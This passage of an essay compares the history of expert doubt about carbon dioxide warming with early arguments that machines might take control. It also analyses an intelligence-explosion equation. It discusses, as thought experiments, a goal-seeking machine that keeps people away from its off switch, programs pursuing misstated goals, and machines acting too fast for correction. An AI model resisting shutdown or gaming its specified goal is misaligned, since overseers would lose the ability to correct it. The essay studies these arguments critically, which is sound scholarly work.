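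Arrhenius's correct reply to the saturation objection appeared in a leading physics journal in 1901, but the objection survived for another fifty years. Lack of evidence explains this only in part. Nobody could yet have turned his reply into a reliable number, because that required quantum theory, better spectra and computers. But few people tried to follow his reasoning, because hardly anyone thought it worth arguing about something that might happen in the very distant future.

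### Water vapour and the oceans

Scientists found the objection about water vapour more persuasive than Koch's tube. Air contains far more water vapour than carbon dioxide, and early twentieth-century spectrographs blurred each gas's absorption into broad bands that seemed to overlap. The historian James Fleming quotes the British meteorologist George Simpson, who wrote in 1929 that it was "now generally accepted" that changes in carbon dioxide could have no appreciable effect on the climate. Simpson's reasons, as Fleming summarises them in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*, were that the gas absorbed in too narrow a band, that it was already having its full effect, and that water vapour dominated the band anyway. A United States Weather Bureau publication of 1941 called the overlap a "fatal blow" to the theory. The 1951 Compendium of Meteorology also dismissed the theory, saying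 that scientists had abandoned it because of the overlap, and attributed the recent warming to normal fluctuation.

Meteorologists knew that air gets drier with height, but they added up all the water vapour between the ground and space and treated the atmosphere as a single layer. Poor instruments explain why they thought the absorption bands of carbon dioxide and water vapour coincided, but not why they ignored the drop in vapour with height.

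Another objection, independent of the arguments about radiation, was that the oceans would absorb most of the added carbon dioxide. Sea water holds about fifty times as much of the gas as the atmosphere. Physics Today reports that Alfred Lotka wrote in a well-known 1924 book that the sea takes up 95 per cent of all the carbon dioxide that enters the air, and that as late as 1955 the expert Kurt Buch called this the main objection to Callendar. Plants also seemed likely to absorb some of the gas, because they grow faster in air that contains more of it. One respected scientist wrote in 1948 that the self-regulating mechanisms of the carbon cycle "can cope with the present influx" from fossil fuel.

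The historian Spencer Weart, who wrote the Physics Today article, thinks there was "something more than science" in this confidence. Almost everyone believed that nature stays in balance. Millions of years of geological history seemed to support the belief, and very few people noticed that industry had grown to the scale of a geological force. The social explanation can include a cultural assumption like this, even if the assumption served nobody's interests in particular. Lotka, for one, also thought that burning the world's coal would lead humanity towards universal prosperity.

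### Hulburt and Callendar

In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt repeated the warming calculation and found that doubling carbon dioxide would raise the temperature by about 4 °C. He also explained that the absorption data were still so poor because physicists were studying the infrared spectrum to learn about quantum mechanics, for which they needed the positions of the lines but not the strength of the absorption. Hardly anyone noticed his paper. Hulburt was an obscure employee of the United States Naval Research Laboratory, and he published in the Physical Review, which few meteorologists read. Nobody refuted him, so the evidence cannot account for the neglect, which is probably the clearest case of a social cause in the theory's early history.

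Callendar got a hearing from meteorologists in London in 1938. According to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*, he opened his paper by acknowledging that few scientists would admit that people could influence anything so vast. Simpson answered that the link between rising carbon dioxide and rising temperature was "rather a coincidence". Perkowitz (2021), in *The climate-change outsider*, adds that meteorologists dismissed Callendar as a "non-expert".

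Callendar's critics also had substantial objections. They rightly distrusted the old carbon dioxide measurements, because a reading could change whenever the wind brought air from a factory or a forest. Nineteenth-century scientists had found more of the gas near a flock of sheep and less in London on a bank holiday. Callendar had calculated only the heat carried by radiation and had left out convection, in which rising warm air carries heat. A warmer atmosphere might also form more clouds, which would reflect sunlight, and he admitted that nobody could calculate this effect. His calculation accounted for only part of the observed warming, giving 0.003 °C a year when thermometers showed 0.005 °C.

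Callendar had a reasonable reply to the objection about the oceans. He argued that the thin surface layer would soon absorb all the carbon dioxide it could, and that the deep water would take thousands of years to come into contact with the air. But nobody knew how fast the oceans turn over. Still, the reception was not entirely hostile. Textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned Callendar, and some scientists accepted his argument that parts of carbon dioxide's absorption bands did not overlap with those of water vapour, or at least kept an open mind.

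In his history for the American Institute of Physics, Weart concludes that the scientists who dismissed Callendar "were reasoning well enough". Most of the warming before 1940 was natural, as they suspected, and the physics of the time could not show whether more carbon dioxide would make much difference. Archer and Pierrehumbert write in *The Sky is Rising!* that the human influence on climate rose above natural variability in the 1970s.

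Elsewhere Weart is much harsher. In Physics Today he remarks on how thin the arguments against warming were and how weak the evidence for them was. The newest infrared absorption data that Callendar could cite in 1938 dated from 1911. Weart and Pierrehumbert wrote that scientists could have understood the main points in the 1930s if they had looked closely.

Callendar's critics were justified in saying that he had not proved that carbon dioxide was already warming the world. But some, including Simpson and the Compendium, went further and said that carbon dioxide could have no appreciable effect, which was not justified. That claim relied on the arguments that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the radiation it could and that water vapour absorbed the same wavelengths. Arrhenius had answered both arguments in 1901, and Hulburt's 1931 calculation contradicted the claim. Before 1950, the idea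 that carbon dioxide could warm the Earth therefore deserved more acceptance than it received.

### How the objections fell

The military research that Plass later relied on removed the overlap objection. During and after the Second World War, American officers wanted to know how infrared travels through the air at the altitudes where their bombers flew, partly because it might help them detect enemies. Researchers measured absorption at low pressure, where the lines are narrow and have clear gaps between them, and found that the most important carbon dioxide lines did not coincide with those of water vapour. They also found that the stratosphere contains hardly any water vapour.

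Computers then let physicists calculate what the new data implied. In 1952 Lewis Kaplan showed that adding carbon dioxide to the upper atmosphere must change the balance of radiation. Plass, whose group at Johns Hopkins University had money from the Office of Naval Research, followed in 1956 with his calculation for the whole atmosphere. He conceded in American Scientist that the air is completely opaque within about one micrometre of the centre of the carbon dioxide band, but pointed to the hundreds of absorption lines outside that interval.

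The ocean objection took longer to answer, and the first new evidence seemed to support it. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess measured carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays over thousands of years, in the wood of trees. Coal and oil are too old to contain any, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. Suess found this dilution in recent wood, which showed that carbon from fuel was reaching the atmosphere. But he put the amount at barely 1 per cent and concluded that the oceans were taking up most of the rest.

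Nobody could say with confidence how fast the oceans absorbed carbon dioxide. In 1957 a reviewer found that estimates of the time a molecule of the gas spends in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years. Suess and Revelle used carbon-14 to estimate about ten years. They and other researchers estimated that the oceans turn over completely in several hundred years, which still seemed fast enough to carry the extra gas into the depths.

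Revelle then realised that most of the gas that enters the sea does not stay there. Dissolving carbon dioxide makes sea water more acid, and the acidity drives some of the gas back into the air. When carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10 per cent, the surface water comes into balance with it after taking up only about 1 per cent more. The surface layer can therefore absorb about a tenth of what a simple calculation suggests, and the sea can take up the rest only as the surface mixes slowly with the deep ocean. Revelle explained this in a short paragraph that he taped onto a finished draft, though it nearly contradicted the draft's general argument. Few readers saw its importance. Callendar read the paper and admitted in 1958 that he still did not understand why the oceans were taking up so little. In 1959 Bolin and Eriksson finally explained the point clearly, and Keeling's first measurements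 the next year showed the gas rising at about the rate their explanation implied.

Revelle's interest in these questions also had a military side. He had directed studies of sea water at Bikini atoll before the nuclear tests of 1946, and in the 1950s American officials wanted to know where radioactive fallout would end up in the oceans. People changed their minds because of measurements, but the timing of those measurements depended on funding. Interest mattered as much as money. The chemical data that Revelle used had been available since the 1930s, but nobody had thought his calculation worth doing. Climatology was then a minor branch of meteorology that collected weather statistics for farmers and engineers, and an ambitious scientist had little reason to spend years on it. The experts mostly believed what the available evidence suggested, but evidence was scarce partly because they had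 not looked for it.

### Predictions without alarm

Neither Arrhenius nor Callendar thought that warming would do harm, so the experts before 1950 were hardly ignoring a warning. In his popular book of 1908, quoted in Distillations, Arrhenius even hoped that more carbon dioxide would bring "more equable and better climates". According to a review of Fleming's book about Callendar, *The Callendar Effect* (American Meteorological Society), Arrhenius expected the gas to rise by only 50 per cent in three thousand years, not to double, as people usually say. Högbom's figures fit this version better. The coal burned in 1896 would have raised the level by about one part in a thousand. If the oceans took up five sixths of that, the yearly rise would be one part in six thousand, or 50 per cent in three thousand years.

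A newspaper could still turn the theory into a warning. In October 1902 the Selma Morning Times, in an item reproduced by the Zinn Education Project, announced that a Swedish professor had "a new theory of the extinction of the human race". It said that burning coal would heat the Earth almost to the boiling point of water in "a few cycles of 10,000 years", although Arrhenius had calculated no such warming.

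Disbelief in carbon dioxide before the 1950s was thus disbelief in a theory about past climates, with a remark about the future attached.

### What became of Plass's forecasts

Plass had forecast that carbon dioxide would rise by 30 per cent and the temperature by 1.1 °C in a century. He wrote that if both had risen by 2000, it would be "firmly established" that carbon dioxide helps to determine the climate.

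Other experts doubted Plass's numbers. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby thought it "almost certain" that they would need many strong revisions. Kaplan, whose earlier work had helped the theory, published a rebuttal in 1960. He argued that Plass had overestimated the effect of halving carbon dioxide by a factor of two or three, and that the gas therefore could not have played a role in the ice ages unless its amount had changed about tenfold. The two then exchanged irritable letters in the journal Tellus. In *The carbon dioxide theory of Gilbert Plass*, Gavin Schmidt (2010) finds that Kaplan's number was closer to the modern value without feedbacks, but that he was wrong about the ice ages. Neither man had calculated the feedbacks, and Schmidt could find no sign that anyone ever settled their technical dispute. Later scientists settled the larger question with faster computers and better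 data.

Schmidt also compared the forecasts with what happened. Carbon dioxide rose by 37 per cent, though this is measured from before industrialisation and so covers more than a century. The temperature rose by about 0.7 °C between 1900 and 2000. Plass got the direction right and the size roughly right, partly by luck. He left out the delay caused by the oceans. He also left out other warming gases and cooling particles, whose effects happened to roughly cancel. In Scientific American in 1959, he predicted a rise of more than 3 °F (1.7 °C) by the end of the century, more than twice the measured increase.

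Both of Plass's conditions were met in 2000, but the theory would have failed his test for a long time before then. When he wrote that the temperature would rise continually for the rest of the century, the Northern Hemisphere had already begun to cool.

### Expert opinion around 1970

Some official bodies and researchers took the warming seriously in the 1960s. Scientists advising the American president wrote in 1965 that the increase in carbon dioxide might produce "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate" by 2000. In 1967 researchers at Princeton doubled the carbon dioxide in a computer model of the atmosphere, and the simulated Earth warmed by a couple of degrees.

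Leading climatologists were still doubtful, but for new reasons. In his 1970 review, Landsberg did not deny that carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, but he thought that little was known about how people change the climate, and that his worst case of 2 °C in 400 years "can hardly be called cataclysmic". He got 400 years by assuming that the gas would keep rising at its current rate, the same mistake that earlier forecasters had made about industry. Hubert Lamb, who had compiled the best records of past climates, called the effects of carbon dioxide "doubtful". He pointed out that the theory could not explain the many large climate shifts he had found since medieval times, and that the Northern Hemisphere had cooled rather sharply since the 1940s. Other scientists argued that smoke and sulphate particles were reflecting sunlight and would cause further cooling.

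Lamb's doubts fit the evidential explanation well. Physicists had answered the old objections by 1960, but measured temperatures did not show the predicted effect, so a climatologist could reasonably wait for more evidence. Landsberg's calm is harder to classify because it depended on a guess about industrial growth and an opinion about how much harm 2 °C of warming would do, neither of which the calculation of warming could settle.

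Sawyer published his forecast in 1972, amid this uncertainty. He expected carbon dioxide to rise by 25 per cent by 2000 and to warm the world by 0.6 °C. The observed warming from the early 1970s to 2000 was about 0.5 °C, according to Physics Today's *Sawyer predicted global warming rate in 1972* (2007), which cites the Australian meteorologist Neville Nicholls. Nicholls called the forecast "perhaps the most remarkable long-range forecast ever made".

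The carbon dioxide part was less exact. Skeptical Science's *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions* reports that Sawyer quoted two estimates for 2000, 400 parts per million from Bolin and 375 from a recent conference, and that the measured value was about 370. The history blog All Our Yesterdays puts the level in September 1972 at 325, so the gas rose by only 14 per cent by 2000. If Sawyer was counting his 25 per cent from 1972, as Bolin's estimate suggests, he owed some of his accuracy to luck, as Plass had. But world temperatures had been falling for decades when he wrote, and he correctly predicted that they would start rising.

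## What the takeover argument rested on before the machines existed

None of the early writers set out the whole argument that machines might take control. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good each supplied parts of it between 1863 and 1965, and the parts fit together like this:

1. Intelligence is a physical mechanism, so people can build it.
2. Machines can become more capable than the people who make them.
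3. A machine pursues the goal its makers gave it, which may differ from the goal they had in mind.
4. A machine may act too fast for people to correct it.
5. Machines may therefore take control of human affairs.

The support for the four premises ranged from a mathematical theorem to a fairy tale, so a reader in 1960 had good reason to accept some more readily than others.

### Building a mind

Butler relied on an analogy with evolution. In his letter to The Press, he traced machines from the lever to the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the time, and treated them as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants. He suggested that machines developed through their usefulness to people, much as living things evolve through natural selection. Engineers were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would become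 to machines what intellect is to people.

Butler's analogy between machines and animals describes a trend but gives no reason why it should end in intelligence. Butler also recognised that machines, unlike animals, are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species", and that people have to fuel and repair them. He answered only that machines already helped to make other machines, and that people had an interest in taking this further.

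Turing had much stronger grounds. In 1936 he imagined a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. He showed how to write any such table as a string of symbols, then described a single machine, the universal machine, that can read another machine's table from its own tape and carry out the same steps. He thus proved that one machine, with enough time and tape, can do the work of every machine of this type.

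The theorem does not settle whether thinking is work of this type. In 1951 Turing argued on The '51 Society, a Manchester radio programme, that it is, or nearly so. He contended that people could build machines that would closely simulate the human mind, but he had no proof.

The brain fills part of the gap because it is an existence proof that a physical object can think. Anyone who rejected the first premise therefore had to say what a brain does that no set of rules could reproduce. But the brain does not show that people can make a thinking object out of switches, or how long they would need. People had the example of birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

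A century after Butler, Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc* returned to the question of whether machines could reproduce. Wiener defined a machine as a device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Suppose someone feeds it random electrical noise, which will sooner or later come close to every possible signal, and records what comes out. That record is enough to work out how the machine would respond to any input, and so to build another that behaves the same way. Wiener called this an existence proof as well. He claimed only that the method would work for fairly simple devices, not that animals reproduce like this or that future machines would.

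### The program that beat its programmer

Wiener supported the second premise with an observation. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described a program he had written to play the game. No computer could examine every possible game of checkers. Samuel estimated that doing so would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move and take 10²¹ centuries, even on a machine far faster than any that existed. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each resulting position. The score was a sum of terms, such as the difference in the number of pieces and the freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. The program then chose the move that led to the best score, on the assumption that its opponent would always make the most damaging reply.

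The program learned by changing the weights. Samuel supplied 38 possible terms besides the count of pieces, but he did not specify how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad for a player. The program used 16 of them at a time. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the earlier score was too low, it gave more weight to the terms that had favoured the position. It also dropped terms that seemed useless and tried others from the list. It practised against a copy of itself that kept the old weights, and when the learning version won, the copy was given the new weights.

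In the first seven games of one test, Samuel's program played extremely badly. Some fairly good amateurs who tried it between the fifteenth and twenty-first games found it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games Samuel reported that people called it a better-than-average player. He concluded that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of play. Wiener more cautiously put the figure at 10 to 20 hours.

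Samuel was no expert at checkers, however. Wiener conceded in *God and Golem* that Samuel could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice, and he repeated this in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), a U.S. News & World Report interview from a few weeks before his death. Wiener still thought it mattered that the machine had learned to win consistently, if only for a time. In a retrospective draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel admitted that even players below master level had found weaknesses in later versions of the program and led it into positions it handled very badly.

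The program's narrowness is a more serious limit on its value as evidence. Samuel distinguished two ways of making machines learn. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which might lead to general-purpose learning machines but was far from practical use. The other was to organise the machine in advance to learn one specific thing and reprogram it for each new task. He chose the second because it already worked. The checkers program is therefore good evidence that a machine can surpass its maker at a task, but very weak evidence that a machine can surpass people in general.

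Good tried to derive the general conclusion from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A Gizmodo article calls this "a simple and elegant proof".

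Only part of the argument for an intelligence explosion is a proof. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on its own design. This gives one better machine, provided that a better one is possible. An explosion also requires each new machine to be a better designer than the last, and the improvements not to shrink from one machine to the next, which later writers have tried to express as an equation. It also does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine that anyone can build the first one.

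### The goal given and the goal intended

Wiener supported the third premise largely with stories. The sorcerer's apprentice commands a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because it does not stop. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory where a machine has just killed his son. In both stories, magic grants exactly what the person asked for. Wiener argued that the same would happen outside fairy tales whenever two agents foreign to each other work towards a shared purpose without fully communicating what it is.

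His practical examples were also imaginary, but closer to engineering. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt before learning that the factory should have stopped production six months earlier. A government uses a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. It trains the machine on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation.

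Samuel's paper contains better evidence for this premise than Wiener's stories do. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, but the program could seldom search that far ahead, so Samuel had it aim for an advantage in pieces. If he reversed the sign of that term, the program played to lose its pieces, and practice could only improve its play toward that goal.

A less obvious error arose in the endgame. With two kings against one, almost every move leads to another winning position, so a program that had stored all these positions would rate the moves equally and might never finish the game. Samuel solved this by lowering the score slightly for each move the win was delayed. Several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "direction sense". He also noted that a program that learns by making its earlier scores match its later ones could, in principle,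 get a perfect match by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by forcing the program to count pieces.

In these cases a machine did, or could have done, what its instructions rewarded without doing what its maker wanted, and more practice would not have corrected it. But Samuel noticed the errors and fixed them, and the worst they caused was bad games of checkers. The cases support the claim that people state goals wrongly, but they do not show that people will fail to notice in time.

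Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He argued that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and he supposed that many a clever Greek slave had really controlled a duller Roman master. The comparison is weak because slaves had purposes of their own before anyone enslaved them, while a machine gets its purposes from its makers. It also fits badly with the story of the apprentice, in which the broom is dangerous because it obeys too literally, not because it disobeys as the slave does. Wiener did not explain how a machine clever enough to manage its owner would still be too literal to understand what the owner meant, or why it would carry on anyway if it did.

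Good recognised the problem but did not solve it. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that writers who quote the sentence often leave out.

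### Too fast to correct

The claim that machines work faster than people came from observation, and by 1960 nobody disputed it. Wiener argued that this speed made machines hard to control, so he doubted that an off switch would be enough. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes are perfect. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because the body sends no signals about its position.

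This is sound, but Wiener could not point to a machine that had escaped correction because of its speed. Samuel's program usually took about 30 seconds per move, and he could change its settings by hand at any time. When Wiener wrote that such programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, he was describing a maker who could not foresee the next move. Samuel could still have switched the computer off. In the bottle factory, even a slow machine could escape correction, because the owner was not paying attention.

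Good expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain does. He did not assume that thinking would speed up in proportion, which would let a machine get through eleven days of human thought in a second. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also need a very large number of parts working at the same time, so faster pulses alone were not enough to make a machine think faster than a person.

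Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a machine without power over anything important cannot take control. Butler thought people would give machines that power, because they were already devoting their lives to tending and improving them. Wiener said in the 1964 interview that talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to "leave it all to 'Tin Mike'". If people let machines become smarter than themselves, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. On this account, a takeover depends on people's choices, just as the amount of warming depends on how much fuel they choose to burn.

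### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Science published Samuel's refutation in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has specified. He held that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) told social scientists that the new field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

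Samuel's refutation works well against Butler's picture of machines as a rival race, but Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having a will. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" had none, and the trouble came from the difference between what the apprentice commanded and what he wanted. Samuel's sentence leaves room for this difference, because a machine that follows the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance" will also follow a mistake in the specification. By allowing for subsidiary intentions, he also conceded that a machine may pursue aims that nobody wrote down if they follow from its specified aims.

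Wiener had set aside the question of will years earlier. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952, Samuel (1981) quotes him as saying that the dangers of the machine came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will.

Nothing comes out of a computer that has not been put in, in the sense that the output follows from the program and the data. But as Wiener replied in *God and Golem*, this does not mean that the programmer knows the output in advance. If Samuel had foreseen all the habits his program would acquire, he could have beaten it easily. Mathematicians likewise had to discover Euclid's theorems, even though the theorems follow from his axioms.

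The idea that a programmer must spell everything out was nevertheless common. In the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) explained that a computer must be told in minute detail both what to do and how to do it. This was true of most programs at the time, but Samuel had begun his 1959 paper by hoping that machines that learned from experience would make much of this detailed work unnecessary. He had told his program what counted as a good result and let it learn part of the method.

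Samuel's choice between magic and the illusion of will does not settle the question either. Someone who thinks the brain is a mechanism already believes that everything it produces comes from heredity and experience, but can still believe that people have new ideas. Wiener made a similar point about checkers when he said that a human player's limited intelligence and imagination also restrict the player's choice of strategies. He did not think these limits differed in kind from the machine's.

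Samuel was still right that nothing computers had done by 1960 suggested a takeover. By 1981 he was relying more on experience than on the nature of programs. He criticised Wiener for underestimating, in 1952, what computers would be able to do, but he also called Wiener's later worry an "almost paranoid obsession", arguing that computers had since done a great deal of good. That is a reasonable argument about the computers of 1981 but a weak one about more capable computers.

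Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the checkers program had done but disagreed about what determines a machine's behaviour and what later machines would be like. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in current debates. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human existence. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs, but the speakers mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it will advance or whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast do not represent everybody, but they disagree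 about largely the same things as Samuel and Wiener did.

### What a hypothetical artifact is

A hypothetical artifact is a kind of made thing that does not yet exist when someone warns about it. A warning about next year's traffic does not concern a hypothetical artifact, because cars already exist, even if next year's cars do not. An artifact stops being hypothetical once somebody builds one. Calling it hypothetical does not imply that it is impossible or unlikely.

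What people can know about something that has not been built depends on whether anyone has designed it. An unbuilt bridge has drawings, but Good had none of an ultraintelligent machine. He defined it only by what it would be able to do, and many different designs could fit that definition.

Unlike the machines, carbon dioxide already existed when Arrhenius wrote in 1896, although an atmosphere with twice as much of it did not. A molecule of the gas from a future coal fire absorbs heat in the same way as one in Tyndall's brass tube, so scientists could measure the harmful property long before there was enough of the gas to do harm. The rest of the calculation concerned what happens when more of the gas enters an existing atmosphere.

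The parts of a future machine also existed in 1960, but they did not determine its goals. Samuel could make his checkers program play to lose instead of to win by changing one sign, on the same IBM computer. An engineer who had measured every switch in that computer could not have learned which goal the program had. Nobody had yet decided what goals an undesigned machine would have, so better instruments could not have revealed them.

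Experts guessed at the design of future machines, with mixed success. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and artificial neural networks are the basis of today's AI systems. Wiener had a hunch in 1964 that within about a decade computers would store their memories in substances related to genes, which did not happen. Good did not guess at the design of the machines after the first, which would be the work of other machines. He wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

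Without a design to examine, one can still argue from function. Suppose a machine pursues some goal and can foresee that people may switch it off. Whatever the goal, the machine will usually fail to reach it once switched off, so it has a reason to keep people from the switch. The argument does not mention circuits or programs. Physicists sometimes reason like this with great success. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on the efficiency of every possible heat engine, including those nobody had invented.

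Arguments from function do avoid the need for a blueprint, but only for machines that fit the description. Samuel's program pursued a goal, but it dealt only with the 32 playing squares of a checkerboard, so it could not represent an off switch or try to keep anyone from using it. The means that serve a goal also depend on the goal. Having more pieces helps a player win at ordinary checkers but hinders one who is trying to lose them. The claim that machines will gather power or resist correction therefore assumes that they will have goals that power and survival serve. That may be true of most goals, but a machine's goals are unknown before there is a design. The argument about the off switch also gives no estimate of how hard a machine would resist or how likely it would be to succeed, whereas Carnot could calculate his limit from two temperatures.

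### Conceivable dangers and real possibilities

The warning of 1960 was a possibility argument, meaning that it described something that could happen without estimating how likely or how large it was. Such arguments are easy to produce, because almost anything is conceivable. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for one that draws a practical conclusion solely from the fact that an action might have a certain result. He recommends checking whether the same kind of reasoning would support the opposite conclusion equally well.

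Good's case fails this check because he argued on both sides. In 1959 he conceded that the machines might exterminate humanity, and in 1965 he opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. If both building it and not building it might be fatal, those possibilities alone give no reason to prefer either course. Wiener's argument about goals is stronger, because there are many more ways to state a purpose wrongly than to state it exactly. A powerful machine with a badly stated purpose is therefore more likely to do unexpected harm than unexpected good.

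The German philosopher Gregor Betz, who works on how to use uncertain forecasts in climate policy, sorts conceivable outcomes into three groups: those people have shown to be consistent with everything they know, those they have shown to be inconsistent with it, and those for which they have shown neither. Nobody has established that an outcome in the third group could really happen.

By 1960, parts of the takeover argument had met Betz's stricter standard. Physical objects can think, because brains do, and a program can beat its author, because one already had. But these facts do not establish the whole argument, since things that are possible separately may not be possible together. Nobody had shown that one machine could be generally more intelligent than people, devoted to a badly stated goal, and beyond correction. Machine takeover was therefore conceivable and unrefuted, but not an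 established possibility.

From about 1900, most experts thought Ångström had ruled out warming, though his argument did not do so. By 1960, work by Plass and Revelle had established that warming was possible and provided an estimate of its size. The evidence for warming was then much stronger than the evidence for takeover, but there were no grounds for dismissing takeover as impossible, because nobody had refuted it. Samuel's denial that machines have a will refuted only a version of the argument that Wiener did not hold.

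### Whether the warning could be tested

Critics of takeover warnings often object that no observation could prove the warnings wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and Butler's letter fails this standard. Butler wrote that the supremacy of the machines was "simply a question of time", but he gave no date, so no number of years without a takeover could refute him. He also treated an objection as support, arguing that if people protest that they cannot destroy all their machines, this proves that they are already slaves.

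Good took more of a risk by predicting an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but he called it only "more probable than not". Forecasts made at slightly better than even odds should be wrong nearly half the time, so the failure of this one counts only mildly against his judgement. It does not count at all against his claim about what such a machine would do, because nobody had built one to test that claim.

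Defenders of the warning can reply that its premises are conditional claims, which people can test on simpler systems. One such claim is that if a program learns from a score that differs from what its maker wants, practice will improve the score without removing the difference. Samuel could have tested this by reversing the sign of the piece count and letting his program practise. If the program had drifted back towards winning, that would have refuted the claim.

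The claim about speed is also testable. Engineers in 1960 could have introduced a fault into a running machine and measured how much warning an operator needed to stop it before it did damage. By repeating this with faster machines, they could have found the speed at which the operator began to fail, at least for that task. Wiener lacked this kind of measurement, and obtaining it did not require an ultraintelligent machine.

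The reply shows that the premises can be tested, but the conclusion still cannot be, because it depends on extrapolating from a checkers program to a machine that can do everything people can. Arrhenius also extrapolated when he calculated the effect of tripling carbon dioxide, but he was dealing with more of the same gas, and later physicists found the law that justified the step. There was no law connecting the behaviour of simple learning programs with that of much more capable ones.

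Someone giving the warning could also count only the results that fit. If a simple program pursues the wrong goal, they can cite it as evidence, and if it behaves well, they can say it was too simple to be dangerous. To make the test fair, Wiener or Good would have had to say beforehand how capable a machine must be before the trouble should appear, and neither did.

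## What happens when the takeover argument is put into numbers

Good described machines that design better machines and so improve ever faster. The simplest equation for this idea is

dx/dt = k·xᵖ

where x is the machines' capability, t is time in years, k sets the pace at the start, and p is a measure of how strongly capability speeds further improvement. If p is 0, capability does not affect the pace, and x rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, the pace rises in proportion to capability, as savings do under compound interest.

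### Three values of p

Suppose that x is 1 at the start and k is 0.1 per year, so that the machines begin by improving at 10 per cent a year. The equation then has these solutions:

- for p = 0.5, x = (1 + 0.05t)²
- for p = 1, x = e^(0.1t)
- for p = 1.5, x = 1 / (1 − 0.05t)²

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Unbounded |

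With p at 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9, and x becomes infinite in year 20. With p at 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With p at 0.5, the first takes 8.3 years and the second 11.7. Good's explosion therefore requires a p above 1. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so with p above 1 the equation describes very fast growth until something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips, stops it.

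When p is close to 1, a small error in it hardly matters at first but matters enormously later. After 20 years, x is 6.2 if p is 0.9 and 9.3 if p is 1.1, a difference that would be hard to detect with rough data. After 100 years, x is about 1,000 if p is 0.9 and unbounded if p is 1.1. The warming calculation is much less sensitive to small errors because warming is proportional to the forcing.

### Capability has no agreed unit

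Arrhenius could give his answer in degrees, but capability, x, has no agreed unit, and p depends on the unit. If p is 1.5, measuring capability by the square of x changes p to 1.25. If x grows exponentially, measuring capability by the logarithm of x turns the curve into a straight line.

A scale with a top score is even worse, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, whatever happens to capability. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) used such a scale to argue that AI research was showing diminishing returns. Its evidence was that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from 52 billion to a projected 250 billion dollars.

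METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a coding task an AI can complete, in hours of human work, on a scale with no upper limit. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had built forecasts on this measure, but they concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which task length would correspond to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would.

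Nobody had measured p on any scale when Good wrote. People still did nearly all the work of designing computers, so there was no feedback to measure.

### Estimating the returns to research

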